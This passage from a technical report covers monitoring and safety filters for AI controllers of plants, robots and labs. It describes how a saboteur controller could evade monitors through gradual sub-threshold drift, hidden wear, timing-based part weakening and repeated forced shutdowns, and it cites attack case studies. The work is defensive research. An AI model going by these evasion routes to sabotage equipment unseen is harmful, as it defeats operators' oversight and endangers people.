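All these methods need a safe fallback, and switching everything off is often not safe. If the pendulum's motor stops, the pendulum falls. If a chemical reactor loses its cooling pump, the reaction may keep producing heat. The Goodyear heat exchanger was out of service when it burst. Engineers therefore have to work out an emergency response for each stage of production, such as diluting the contents, keeping a pump running or venting the pressure.

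A fallback can also depend on supplies that a controller can use up with ordinary commands. Suppose a reactor needs 30 cubic metres of water for emergency cooling, and the controller draws the reserve down to 20 to clean some pipes. The reactor's temperature hasn't changed, but there is no longer enough water to cool it in an emergency. The filter can prevent this only if it treats the water reserve as part of the plant state.

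Some steps can't be undone. Once two chemicals have mixed, reversing the pump doesn't separate them, so the filter must reject a dangerous addition before it starts. Engineers can make this easier by dividing a large addition into small portions and letting each one react before releasing the next. When a step can't be divided, such as releasing a gas into the air, a person who has independent readings could approve it.

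A saboteur could also exploit the fallback. An AI controller that keeps pushing the plant towards its limits could cause repeated shutdowns, each of which costs money and may strain the equipment. The owners should therefore treat frequent interventions as a warning. They would have replaced a plant controller long before 84% of its commands needed changing. After an emergency stop on Nesti and colleagues' rover, the neural network could not drive again until a person had acknowledged the stop, which is a sensible rule for any controller under suspicion.

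### Is there enough time?

An alarm is useful only if

time to the unsafe region > detection time + response time

The response time runs from the alarm through the operator's decision and the movement of the valves to the plant's reaction. If the invented vessel has no filter, only the alarm at a sum of 1.4 described earlier, the alarm sounds three pairs of commands before the vessel becomes unsafe. When the controller sends one pair a minute, operators have three minutes, which is too short if they need five. At that rate, a statistical test that needs 29 readings, taken once a minute, would raise its alarm 18 minutes after the vessel had become unsafe. If the controller sends one pair an hour, the operators have three hours to respond to the 1.4 alarm.

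Owners can also gain time by slowing the plant down. If each pair raises the setpoints by only 0.5 units, the same alarm gives the operators about ten minutes, which is enough time to respond.

A filter has almost no detection time because it tests each command before the plant receives it, but its fallback still takes time to work. At 3 metres per second, Nesti and colleagues' rover could travel 30 centimetres during the 100 milliseconds its monitor may take to react, before it starts to brake. Engineers have to include such delays in the margin. Otherwise, as *Physical AI* warns, late sensor information can invalidate the guarantee.

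### Hazards outside the model

The main limitation of safety filters is that their guarantee covers only the hazards engineers described and the quantities the plant measures. Sahin and colleagues' filter kept the car's centre of gravity in the corridor, but it did nothing to prevent rollover, overheating or tyre wear, or to keep the car's corners inside the line. The vessel's filter would allow heating and cooling cycles that slowly crack the metal, because no sensor measures that damage. Owners still need inspections and the monitoring methods described earlier to catch harm from hazards the filter's designers left out.

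The guarantee also weakens when measurements are wrong. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) simulated a robot carrying objects near a battery's terminals. The filter kept a 10-millimetre safety margin, but the researchers gave it clearances that were wrong by 20 millimetres. Hazards still occurred in 9.4% of runs, compared with 26.9% without the filter.

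Filters can allow for bad readings, with some loss of production. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) applies the barrier condition to every plant state consistent with the readings, given that some readings may be false. If the invented vessel's level might be 4 points higher than its gauge shows, the true margin might be 0.04 smaller than it appears. The filter would then block the sixth pair instead of the seventh.

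The more the readings might be wrong, the more the plant's operation has to be restricted. In a simulation of two connected tanks, Vlahakis and colleagues found that the set of safe states shrank as they allowed for longer hidden attacks, and under some attacks it became empty. Moving the level sensor from the first tank to the second made the plant less vulnerable and kept the set from becoming empty.

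Du and Chan argue that a filter can limit the physical effect of a language model's error whatever caused it, but they find that researchers have rarely proved that control loops containing such models are stable. A filter might keep a vessel within safe limits while the model's changing setpoints make the temperature swing constantly between them.

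## Does the problem change with robots and laboratory machines?

The basic problem is the same with robots, but the plant state is harder to describe and there is less time to act. A few temperatures, pressures and levels may be enough to describe the state of a chemical vessel. A robot's state includes the position of every joint, whatever its gripper is holding, the objects around it and any person who has just reached across the table. Lowering the robot's arm by ten centimetres is safe over an empty table but dangerous if someone's hand is underneath.

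A robot arm can hit something within a second of receiving an ordinary command, so a statistical test that needs 29 readings taken a minute apart is too slow to prevent a collision. However, many robots can stop and hold still, which is an advantage over chemical reactors.

With 3D printers and laboratory machines, sabotage may also make the product dangerous or the results wrong without damaging the machine.

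### A safe plan that ends in a collision

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SENTINEL*, test AI models that control simulated household robots. They write the safety rules in *temporal logic*, a notation for statements about what must hold at different times. One rule is

G(StoveOn → F StoveOff)

G means "at every moment", the arrow means "if this, then that", and F means "at some point from then on". The rule requires that whenever the stove is on, the robot eventually turns it off. Checking each command separately can't enforce this, because turning on a stove is harmful only if nobody turns it off.

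The formula sets no deadline, so a robot that left the stove on for a week would still satisfy it. Temporal logic can express deadlines, but Zhan and colleagues left them out because current household simulators don't keep time accurately enough. Their tests therefore provide little evidence about harm that depends on timing.

Zhan and colleagues test each model at three levels. The model first translates written safety rules into formulas, and software checks whether each formula is logically equivalent to the correct one. Next, the model writes a plan, which the software checks against the rules. Finally, a simulated robot carries out the model's actions. Because the same model may act differently each time, they run each task five times and merge the runs into a tree. The software then looks for any branch that breaks a rule.

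| Model | Rules translated correctly | Safe plans | Safe runs | Runs both safe and successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 89.9% | 67.3% | 51.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4% | 91.9% | 55.0% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 84.5% | 96.5% | 34.9% | 15.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.1% | 91.2% | 26.9% | 11.1% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best of these at translating rules and planning, but only about a third of its runs were safe. Part of the drop between plans and runs may come from the test, since Zhan and colleagues checked them in different simulators with different tasks. But some of the failures could only have appeared during execution.

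In one of these, the plan looked safe, but the robot picked up a wine bottle and then opened an overhead cabinet while holding it, which caused a collision. Both actions were ordinary. Reversing their order would not necessarily have helped, because the open cabinet might then have blocked the robot's way to the bottle. Whether either order is safe depends on the sizes and positions of the arm, bottle and cabinet, which the plan doesn't include.

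Lit candles caused similar trouble. The robot had to keep them at least half a metre from anything flammable, but in 100 runs of 20 candle tasks, GPT-5 never finished a task safely. In one run, the robot carried the candle past a towel on its way to the right place. Zhan and colleagues then added a crude safety filter that put out the candle whenever something flammable came into view. The filter still failed in most of the tasks, partly because the robot couldn't see objects outside the camera's view. Putting out the candle would also defeat the purpose of a task that needed it for light.

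Having a language model review the whole run was a poor substitute for formal rules. Claude Opus 4.7 missed or misidentified the hazard in nearly 83% of the unsafe runs it judged, even though it had the history that an approver who sees one command at a time lacks. The formal checker detects every broken rule in a run it examines, but it covers only the rules that people wrote and the runs it sampled.

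### Hazards that develop during a task

Several benchmarks test whether AI models can detect hazards, but many don't follow a task from start to finish. *SAFEMIND* (2025) includes 498 tasks in which the order of steps matters, such as filling a pot with water before turning on the stove. Each task starts from a single image, so it tests whether a model can plan a safe order but not whether it detects a hazard that appears later.

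The timing of the safety check also matters. According to *CAPSafe* (2026), the VestaBench benchmark relies mainly on the final state of the household. A check of the final state would miss the danger if a robot carried a candle past a towel and then set it down safely. *EMBGuard* (2026) describes another benchmark, IS-Bench, that tests some safety conditions before every action and others only at the end.

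The newest of these benchmarks, *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), is closer to the problem of gradual harm. Each of its 540 tasks shows a model two to eight images of a robot at work. The model has to decide whether the robot should continue, refuse, ask a question, take precautions, recover from a failure or call a person. To get credit, it must choose the right response, explain the danger and propose a workable next step.

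The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, managed all three in 61.5% of the tasks. It told the robot to continue in only 3.4% of the cases that called for refusing, asking, taking precautions or calling a person, but it held the robot back in 42.1% of the cases in which continuing was safe. Cui and colleagues also trained two small models on safety examples. These never continued when they should have intervened, but they intervened in 71.9% of the safe cases, so a factory using them as monitors would soon switch them off.

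The images came from AI-generated videos, and no robot carried out the answers. The test also measures whether a model can recognise danger, not whether it would avoid causing it. The same skill would help a controller cause harm deliberately.

### Sabotaging what the machine makes

A robot can spoil a product with an error too small for anyone nearby to see. In *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*, Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues (2017) took over the controller of a commercial robot arm and tampered with it, which made the arm stray slightly less than 2 millimetres when told to move in a straight line. They point out that an error this size can ruin a part, depending on the work. They did not make any parts, so how often this would happen is unknown.

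The arm's program still described a straight line, so checking the program would not have revealed the error. An AI system with authority over the arm could send a path that was 2 millimetres off without tampering with the controller. The owners could catch that more easily, by comparing the recorded path with the drawing of the part.

Quarta and colleagues also made the operator's display show the motors as off when they were on. Such a false reading is more dangerous with a robot than with most plants, because an operator may rely on it when deciding whether to step inside the cage.

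*dr0wned* (2016) tested a sabotaged part until it failed. The researchers broke into a computer connected to a 3D printer and altered the design of a drone propeller so that it came out weaker inside. They fitted it to a drone with three normal propellers. The sabotaged propeller survived 1 minute and 43 seconds of flight, including three rapid climbs, and broke during the fourth. The drone fell and shattered, destroying a motor and the camera.

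This was a single flight of a hobby drone, but it shows that damage can occur far from the machine that caused it. The printer was unharmed, and no sensor on it would have reported a problem. The sabotage required only one altered file, not a sequence of commands. But the paper cites experiments in which slight delays between printed layers changed the strength of the finished samples. A controller could therefore weaken a part through timing alone, even if every layer had the correct shape.

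The researchers believe a simple visual inspection would have missed the defect. A spin test would probably have found it. In the laboratory, normal propellers withstood more than 15,000 revolutions per minute for over five minutes, while a sabotaged one broke at 10,457 after about ten seconds.

### Small errors in position

Vehicles and drones can go badly off course through errors that are each too small to trigger an alarm. A hypothetical delivery robot receives a satellite position every second. Its monitor predicts each position from the previous one and the robot's speed, and accepts a difference of up to half a metre. If someone falsifies the positions so that each is half a metre further off than the last, every one passes, and after a minute the robot is 30 metres off course.

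The monitor fails because it starts each prediction from a position that may already be false. It could instead keep a separate estimate based on the robot's wheels and steering. If that estimate is wrong by at most 2% of the distance travelled, the error after 90 metres is at most 1.8 metres. With the half-metre tolerance added, an undetected attacker could push the robot about 2.3 metres off course instead of 30.

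The wheel estimate also drifts, so over a long journey the robot needs to check its position against something fixed, such as a marker on a wall. A drone has no wheels, but it can compare satellite positions with data from its motion sensors or with camera images. As with watermarking, wind may cause the monitor to flag a correct reading as false.

Even with better detection, an attacker can still introduce some error without being detected, as the watermarking tests on a wheeled robot showed. Designers therefore have to leave a margin for this error. If a vehicle's estimated position may be wrong by up to 2 metres, a filter that keeps the vehicle in a corridor has to keep the estimate at least 2 metres from each edge.

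### Automated laboratories

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments and robots carry them out. *Safe-SDL* points out that traditional laboratory safety relies on people being present to use their judgement and intervene. A technician who notices an odd smell or a cracked tube will usually stop, but a robot without the right sensor will carry on.

Ordinary steps can easily combine to cause harm in such a laboratory. A centrifuge is balanced when tubes of equal weight sit opposite each other. Removing a tube and starting the centrifuge are both normal steps, but starting it after removing one tube may damage it. Similarly, if a robot swaps two racks of samples and the software identifies samples by their position, every later step can run correctly while the results from those racks are recorded under the wrong samples. Scanning a barcode on each tube before using it would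 catch the mistake.

Calibration drift is harder to notice. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) describes incubators whose carbon dioxide sensors have gone too long without calibration. An incubator's readings may match its setpoint while the actual conditions inside have changed. Such errors can affect many experiments unnoticed. If software uses the results to choose the next experiments, false data can misdirect months of research, much as the fast16 malware could have done by falsifying simulations.

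In *AEGIS*, Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for an inexpensive robot that moves liquids between tubes. One error the monitor checks for is reusing a pipette tip from a DNA sample on a control that should contain no DNA. Every movement is permitted, and the manufacturer's simulator accepts the program, but the control becomes worthless.

Before a run, a language model checks the robot's program against 22 rules written by people. On 24 test programs it scored 0.97, where 1 would mean finding every error with no false alarms. Two of the supposedly correct programs, which came from the manufacturer's examples, contained a real mistake. The score shows that the model can apply the rules reliably, but the test didn't measure whether it would find an error that no rule covers, because each planted error broke one of the 22.

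During the run, a camera monitors the pipette. In a live test, it detected a missing tip in all five attempts. When the robot delivered too little liquid, it detected the error in three of five attempts with red dye, three of five with yellow dye, and none of five with water, because water wasn't visible to the camera. Some laboratory robots costing $100,000 or more avoid this problem by measuring the pressure in each pipette.

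The system took about 13 seconds to stop the robot after detecting a problem. That may be soon enough to save the remaining samples, but an arm moving at only a quarter of a metre per second would travel more than 3 metres in that time.

*LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates a laboratory's existing written safety rules into conditions that software can test before each action. To prevent an overflow, for example, the software needs the container's capacity and the amount already in it, which the command to pour doesn't include.

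In simulation, the rate of unsafe events was 23.8% with the full system and 39.5% when an untrained model translated the rules. Both systems included a monitor, so the comparison mostly shows the value of better translation. Translation is still the weak point. For rules from unfamiliar sources, the full system reproduced the exact condition only 23.1% of the time, although a differently written condition may sometimes work equally well.

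Rules about waiting are especially relevant to harm by timing. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) proposes a monitor that keeps checking time limits during long pauses, when no commands arrive, but it has yet to be tested systematically on real hardware. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) proposes simulating each run in advance to check container volumes, stirring speeds and the space around moving parts. That could catch collisions like the one with the bottle and cabinet, if the simulation includes the correct position of every object. *PREVENT* (2025) warns that a mobile robot's usual sensors can miss a dropped vial or a spill, so the real laboratory may no longer match the simulated one.

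Some simpler precautions work even if the controller might be untrustworthy. The platform in *La Agente Óptima* (2026) doesn't start experiments until a technician has set up the robot, and the setup program runs only on the computer beside the robot. The platform also keeps its record of failures when the server restarts, so a remote AI agent can't erase the record by restarting the server.

### Which safeguards carry over?

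Limits on speed and force carry over well because they don't depend on the robot's task. Quarta and colleagues mention a standard that sets the maximum force and pressure a robot may apply to each part of a person's body. The limits have to be somewhere the controller can't change them. The arm Quarta and colleagues studied had a safety board that users couldn't reprogram, made mostly of fixed circuits. But of the 20 robotics experts who answered their survey, 60% had needed to customise their robots' safety measures.

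A slow, gentle arm can still be dangerous if it is holding a knife. Keeping it away from people avoids that problem, at least while it doesn't drop or throw anything. The required distance depends on how fast everyone is moving:

distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + braking distance

Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards them at 1 metre per second. If the system takes 0.1 seconds to react and the arm then needs 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop, the person covers 0.64 metres in that time and the arm covers 0.25 metres, so the minimum distance is 0.89 metres. A real system would add a margin for errors in measuring where the person is. The rule works without judging the robot's intentions, but it doesn't protect the product or the robot itself.

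Trajectory checks can protect both robots and laboratory machines if they include the object in the gripper and the whole path of the arm. They need more preparation than in a plant with a fixed layout, because a robot's surroundings change whenever someone moves an object such as a chair. The checks also have to finish before the arm moves, since there may be no time to correct the movement afterwards.

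Only inspection of the finished product would have caught the weakened propeller. The test has to measure what matters, such as strength, and it may destroy the part, so manufacturers can't always test everything. If a controller spoils a fraction q of the parts and an inspector tests n parts chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one bad part is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If one part in a hundred is bad, testing 300 parts gives a 95% chance of finding at least one bad part, but if only one in a thousand is bad, the same chance requires testing about 3,000. The inspector should choose which parts to test after the machine has made them, because a controller given the selection in advance could make those parts properly.

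## What test plants and attack datasets exist, and what do their scores show?

Researchers test most plant monitors on recordings from a few small or simulated plants. The results are reasonable evidence that monitors can detect an outsider who abruptly interferes with a plant, though common scoring methods exaggerate how well they do so. The results provide little evidence about whether monitors can detect slow sabotage by a controller that has permission to send commands.

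### The main plants and recordings

SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) is a small working treatment plant at iTrust, a cybersecurity research centre in Singapore. It filters about 19 litres of water a minute in six stages, each with its own PLC. *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017) describes eleven days of recordings from the plant, with attacks on the last four days. Aoudi and colleagues later used the data to test PASAD. A neighbouring plant, WADI (Water Distribution), can take in SWaT's treated water and distribute it.

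BATADAL was a 2017 contest for attack detectors on C-Town, the simulated water network on which Maurya and colleagues later tested EPASAD. HAI, in South Korea, joins a real boiler, turbine and water-treatment rig through a simulator of power generation. This setup, in which real controllers run a partly simulated plant, is called hardware-in-the-loop. The Tennessee Eastman process, the simulated chemical plant described earlier, has no single standard set of attacks, so the table uses the five that Aoudi and colleagues published.

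| Resource | Signals | Attack-free data | Attacks | Average attack | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT, 2015 data | 51 | 7 days | 36 | 25 minutes | Free on request |
| WADI | 123 | 14 days | 15 | 11 minutes | Free on request |
| BATADAL | 43 | 365 days, simulated | 14 | 64 hours | Open download |
| HAI, version 23.05 | 86 | 249 hours | 52 | Under 4 minutes | Open licence |
| Tennessee Eastman | 41 | Part of each recording | 5 | Hours | Open download |

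Each average is the total attack time divided by the number of attacks. The attack times for SWaT, WADI and HAI come from *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026), which lists 12.1%, 5.8% and 4.0% of their test readings as falling within an attack. The HAI figures match the version described on the project's page, *HAI Dataset* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2023).

GRFICS is a free virtual plant in which a software PLC controls a simulated chemical reactor. Users can stage attacks on it, but it is not a dataset of recorded ones, so it has no fixed number of attacks.

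iTrust's *Terms of usage of datasets* forbids users to pass on the Singapore data, and iTrust has answered no questions about the data since July 2022. According to iTrust's *Water Distribution (WaDi)*, the centre removed some WADI readings in 2019 because the plant had been unstable, so older and newer scores may come from different data.

### How many of the attacks are gradual?

Goh and colleagues sort SWaT's attacks by the points and stages they target. A *point* is a sensor or actuator that the attacker manipulates, and a *stage* is one of the plant's six treatment steps.

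| Place of attack | Number of attacks |
|---|---|
| One stage, one point | 26 |
| One stage, several points | 4 |
| Several stages, one point in each | 2 |
| Several stages, several points | 4 |

This division is based on how many points are attacked, regardless of how many steps the attack takes. Stopping three pumps at the same moment counts as an attack on several points, while raising a single setpoint twenty times counts as an attack on one. The ten attacks on more than one point are therefore not necessarily multi-step, and some of the other 26 may be gradual.

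Goh and colleagues describe two attacks in detail, and both were abrupt. In one, they shut off a pump and falsified a tank's level reading for 12 minutes to make the tank overflow. In the other, they falsified a level reading for seven minutes so that a pump would keep running while its tank emptied. They say running the tank dry could damage the pumps "given sufficient time", so the recording shows the start of a harmful process but not the harm. Both attacks relied on false readings, not just on genuine commands.

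The number of attacks in the SWaT dataset is uncertain. iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* and *Intrusion Detection in Binary Process Data* (2020) both count 41, but the categories listed in the 2020 paper add up to 36. The paper notes that some attacks didn't affect the process, which may account for the difference. iTrust doesn't break down WADI's 15 attacks by speed or number of steps.

BATADAL is easier to judge because *Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms* (Taormina, Galelli and colleagues, 2018) describes all 14 attacks. Each starts with a sudden change, such as a false tank level, a slower pump or a new threshold for switching pumps on. The attacker maintains the manipulation for 24 to 110 hours while tanks slowly fill or empty. In ten of the attacks, the attacker also falsifies what the operators see.

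One BATADAL attack comes close to sabotage through wear. The attacker changes the thresholds for two pumps so that the pumps switch on and off continuously for 80 hours. But the contest data contain only one reading an hour, so a monitor would detect little of the switching. The attacker also replays old readings to hide it.

HAI has the most variety. *Two ICS Security Datasets and Anomaly Detection Contest* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes version 21.03, which contains 25 single attacks and 25 combinations. It lists 27 basic manipulations used in this version and the one before it. Eight follow a "trapezoidal profile", in which a value ramps to a new level, stays there and ramps back. Another four repeat a short change several times. These are the closest in the table to a gradual sequence, but they can't be very slow, because the average attack in version 23.05 lasts less than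 four minutes.

In the five Tennessee Eastman attacks, the attacker holds one valve or reading at a wrong value for hours. As in BATADAL, the plant drifts slowly after a single change. None of the attacks described for these plants is clearly a long series of openly sent, individually permitted commands.

### One alarm, full marks

Many published scores for these datasets are too high because of a rule called *point adjustment*. If a detector flags at least one reading during an attack, the rule treats every reading in that attack as correctly flagged.

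To see what this does, take the usual score, F1:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of attack readings the detector flagged, FP is the number of normal readings it flagged, and FN is the number of attack readings it missed. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged readings that belong to an attack, with recall, the share of attack readings the detector flagged.

In a hypothetical test, a plant produces one reading a minute for 10,000 minutes, including a single 500-minute attack. The detector flags ten readings. Nine are false alarms, and the tenth comes 400 minutes into the attack, after the tank has overflowed.

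| | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without point adjustment | 1 | 9 | 499 | 10% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| With point adjustment | 500 | 9 | 0 | 98.2% | 100% | 99.1% |

A detector can score well without using any data from the plant. If it flags each reading at random with a probability of 1%, the chance that it flags at least one of the 500 attack readings is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. It will also raise about 95 false alarms, but its adjusted F1 will usually still be around 91%. Long attacks help such a detector most, because it has more chances to detect one and gets more credit when it does.

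*Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024) reports that Kim and colleagues tested random anomaly scores on real datasets. With point adjustment, the random scores beat the leading methods on most benchmarks, but without it they came last. *Position* (2024), which uses SWaT and WADI, includes a detector that flags each reading with a probability of one half, to show how much of a high score can come from noisy output.

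The rule has a sensible purpose. *Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series on Large-scale Fluid Handling Plant* (2022) argues that, in a plant, it matters whether the detector flagged the problem, not how many times its score crossed the threshold. An operator who gets one alarm can look at the readings and find the rest. The mistake is to apply the adjustment to precision too. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) points out that calculating precision before the adjustment would avoid the problem. In the invented test, precision would then be 10% and recall 100%, for an F1 of about 18%.

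Adjusted recall also ignores how early a detector raises the alarm. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) gives the example of an attack lasting seven readings, where a detector that flags the first three gets the same adjusted recall as one that flags three later ones. Early alarms matter in slow sabotage because operators need time to act before a vessel bursts. One proposed repair counts an attack as detected only if the alarm comes within a set number of readings of the attack's start. Another requires the detector to flag a minimum share of the attack, which prevents a single lucky hit from counting as a detection but still gives no credit for being early.

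Better measures exist, but few researchers had adopted them by 2021. Another survey titled *SoK*, by Lamberts, Wolsing and colleagues (2023), examined 609 papers on industrial attack detectors. Of the measures those papers used, 89.8% treated each reading separately. Only 48 papers reported how long detection took. At least a fifth of the papers that reported recall included no measure of how the detector behaved in normal operation, so a detector that always raised an alarm could have matched their best result.

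### The best of many attempts

A detector has settings, such as its threshold and how much past data it uses. If researchers try fifty combinations on the test data and publish the best score, that score partly reflects luck. Plant owners can't choose settings this way because they don't have labelled recordings of future attacks.

*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) measures how much choosing the best of several attempts can inflate a score. Lyu gave random detectors repeated attempts, kept the best result, and checked how often it reached 90% of the best real detector's score. With a single attempt, this was rare under all the newer measures meant to replace point adjustment. But under one of them, affiliation-F1, a random detector reached that mark on at least a quarter of the test series after three attempts and on 98% after 41. Repeated attempts made little difference under measures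 based on precision and recall, with one exception. The six benchmarks didn't include SWaT, WADI or HAI, but researchers can just as easily select the best of many attempts on those.

In a contest that Shin and colleagues ran on HAI data, teams could submit results up to three times a day for about two months. A live ranking scored them on 30% of the test data, and the organisers hid the scores for the full test data until the end. The seven winning teams scored between 0.970 and 0.980 on the live ranking, but between 0.918 and 0.938 on the full test data. Repeated submissions let teams tune their detectors to the live score, and hiding the full score partly corrected for this.

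Shin and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, with teams having tuned their detectors to the part of the data they could see. But the organisers' simple baseline fell even further, from 0.923 to 0.842, so the hidden data were probably harder as well. The changes in rank are better evidence of overfitting, since the teams that finished third and seventh had been 20th and 22nd in the live ranking.

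### When the training data don't match the test

Some researchers make the test too easy by shuffling their data before dividing it into training and test sets. Lamberts and colleagues describe a study of a miniature gas pipeline in which the researchers did this with all the recorded messages, so the detector had probably seen examples of every attack before the test began.

Other tests put the detector at a disadvantage. Goh and colleagues started recording SWaT with empty tanks, which took five to six hours to fill. A detector trained on the whole recording learns a start-up that doesn't occur again in the test. According to dataset notes on Ecosyste.ms, researchers often skip the first half hour, but this leaves most of the filling in the training data.

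The labels also cause trouble after an attack ends. They mark when the attacker started and stopped, but the plant takes time to recover. After the 12-minute attack on SWaT's tank, the readings took nearly two hours to settle. A detector that correctly reports abnormal conditions during that time is scored as raising false alarms. Some of the other attacks were only ten minutes apart, so it is hard to tell which one caused a given alarm.

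Testing a detector on several plants would show how much its score depends on the quirks of one recording, but Lamberts and colleagues found that 509 of the 609 papers used only one dataset. *IPAL* (2021) makes wider tests easier by translating data from different plants into one format. It compares three existing detectors and tests how well they transfer to WADI and HAI.

The high share of attacks in the test data also inflates precision. Suppose a detector flags 90% of attack readings and 1% of normal ones. On SWaT, where attacks make up 12% of the test data, about 93% of its alarms would be correct. In a plant that is under attack for one hour a year, only about 1% of its alarms would be correct.

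### What BATADAL's ranking rewarded

BATADAL avoided point adjustment. Half of each team's score depended on how early its detector caught each attack, relative to the attack's length. The other half was the average of two shares: the attack hours it flagged and the safe hours it did not flag. A detector that never raises an alarm therefore scores 0.25, and one that always raises an alarm scores 0.75. Taormina and colleagues say they meant to favour detection, because missing an attack is worse than raising a false alarm.

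The table shows how seven teams did on the seven attacks in the final test, with an alarm that is always on added for comparison. The test also contained 1,682 safe hours.

| Main method | Score | Attacks detected | Attack hours flagged | False alarm hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation of the water network | 0.970 | 7 | 95% | 5 |
| Outlier tests, neural network and principal components | 0.949 | 7 | 92% | 69 |
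| Principal components alone | 0.927 | 7 | 84% | 5 |
| Recurrent neural networks | 0.894 | 6 | 89% | 45 |
| Physical rules and deep learning | 0.802 | 7 | 86% | 541 |
| Control rules and statistical patterns | 0.773 | 7 | 33% | 14 |
| Permanent alarm | 0.750 | 7 | 100% | 1,682 |
| Random forest trained on earlier attacks | 0.534 | 3 | 40% | 195 |

The sixth team's detector caught every attack and gave false alarms during only 14 hours, yet it scored only slightly higher than a detector that always signals an attack. Most operators would surely prefer it to the fifth team's detector, which gave false alarms during almost a third of the hours without an attack.

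A simple method did as well as more complex ones. *Principal component analysis*, a standard calculation closely related to the one in PASAD, finds the main patterns in which signals vary together. On its own it came third, ahead of the recurrent neural networks (fourth) and the deep-learning entry (fifth). Shin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the HAI contest, where all seven winners had built on the simple baseline, and how they cleaned the data and processed the prediction errors seemed to matter more than the model. Complex detectors may still be useful, since careful processing raised the score a good deal, but these results give owners a reason to ask what a complex detector catches that a simple one misses.

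The winning team could also use the computer model of C-Town that had generated the data, an advantage few monitors have, although it had to estimate how much water customers were using. Taormina and colleagues warn that unreliable models and irregular demand could hinder the method in a real network.

Seven attacks are too few to rank detectors with confidence. Even a monitor that caught all 14 attacks in BATADAL's two sets could miss up to about 19% of similar attacks, at the 95% confidence level, because 0.81¹⁴ is about 0.05. Showing that it misses fewer than 1% would take about 300 attacks without a miss. Both estimates assume the test attacks are a fair sample of future attacks, which is doubtful if a capable opponent chooses the future ones.

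### What a test of an AI controller would need

Red-teaming an AI process controller means testing it by having it or a stand-in try to cause harm. Researchers would need a plant that responds to commands. In a recording, the next reading stays the same even if the monitor blocks a command, and the attacker can't change its plan.

The controller should have legitimate authority and a real job, such as keeping a vessel productive at low cost. It would send setpoints by the normal route and receive the same readings as an ordinary controller. In the HAI attacks, by contrast, the attacker changes setpoints and hides this from the operators' screen. A monitor trained to detect hidden changes may not help against a controller whose changes are all logged.

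Each task should last days of plant time, or weeks if the harm is wear. Simulators make this practical because they can run faster than a real plant. The readings also have to be frequent enough to show rapid switching, which isn't visible in BATADAL's hourly data.

The same AI model should also run the plant many times without attempting sabotage. Otherwise a monitor might score well just by recognising that an AI system is at the controls. These runs should include start-ups, repairs and mistakes, because false alarms are most likely then. They would show how often a monitor flags a controller that isn't sabotaging the plant, which an operator needs to know before shutting a controller down.

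The simulator must track damage that the sensors don't show, for example with Miner's rule. Otherwise, a controller could ruin every pump without the test recording any damage. The descriptions of the datasets above mention no measure of accumulated wear.

The monitor has to be part of the control loop, able to block commands, call an operator or hand control to a backup. Otherwise the test can't include response time or a controller that adapts to being watched. The people who tune the monitor should not see the final attacks beforehand, because they could tune it to those attacks. The HAI contest kept its full scores hidden for the same reason.

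Finally, the score should measure physical harm before detection. In an invented comparison, a controller tries to wear out a pump in ten runs. Monitor A catches it nine times, when the pump has lost 40% of its life on average. Monitor B catches it seven times, after a loss of 5%. A missed run destroys the pump. The average loss is

A: 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 100% = 46%

B: 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 100% = 33.5%

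Monitor B allows less harm, although it detects fewer attacks. If the pump were a reactor whose failure could kill someone, the three missed runs would matter far more, and a single average wouldn't be enough. The comparison is fair only if both monitors raise false alarms equally often. The same condition applies to Urbina and colleagues' measure of how far an undetected attacker can push a plant from normal operation.

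### Parts that already exist

Some of these parts are available. In December 2023, SWaT and WADI ran for 105 hours without attacks, and the two plants were linked for the last 100 hours. Researchers could use the recording to measure how many false alarms a detector trained on the older data would raise years later. But the recording covers only conventional operation, so it can't show how an honest AI controller behaves.

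iTrust's *Critical Infrastructure Security Showdown (CISS)* provides a live opponent. Participants attack SWaT in real time while researchers and companies try out their detectors. The attackers can change their plans, which makes this a harder test than a recording. The 2019 exercise lasted four days, with the plant running for eight hours on each, which is too short for most kinds of wear. It also tests outsiders, not a controller that already runs the plant.

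HAI's developers estimate from the baseline's scores in two contests that the attacks in version 22.04 are about four times as hard to detect as those in the previous version. Version 23.05 adds 225 signals from inside the boiler's control system. Sherlock (Wagner, Wolsing and Serror, 2025) extends testing beyond water with data from simulated power grids of three sizes. These datasets are all recordings, although Sherlock's simulator could in principle run new attacks. PLCBench partly makes up for this by testing AI agents on industrial controllers.

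No public testbed seems to meet all the requirements for testing an AI controller. Researchers could probably build a first version by connecting an AI controller to GRFICS or the Tennessee Eastman simulation and adding a monitor and a calculation of wear. Finding out whether the results hold for real equipment would be harder, because checking the wear calculation would require wearing out real pumps.

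## What have AI agents done when given access to industrial controllers?

AI agents have driven simulated plants into harmful states by sending commands to real industrial controllers, and in one company's laboratory they moved a real robot arm. Outside the laboratory, the best-documented attempt on a plant's control systems failed at a login page. An agent here is an AI model connected to software tools that reads the result of each action before choosing the next. People had directed the agents to attack in all these cases, so the results show what agents can do but give little evidence of how one would behave if it ran a plant.

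### Real controllers, simulated plants

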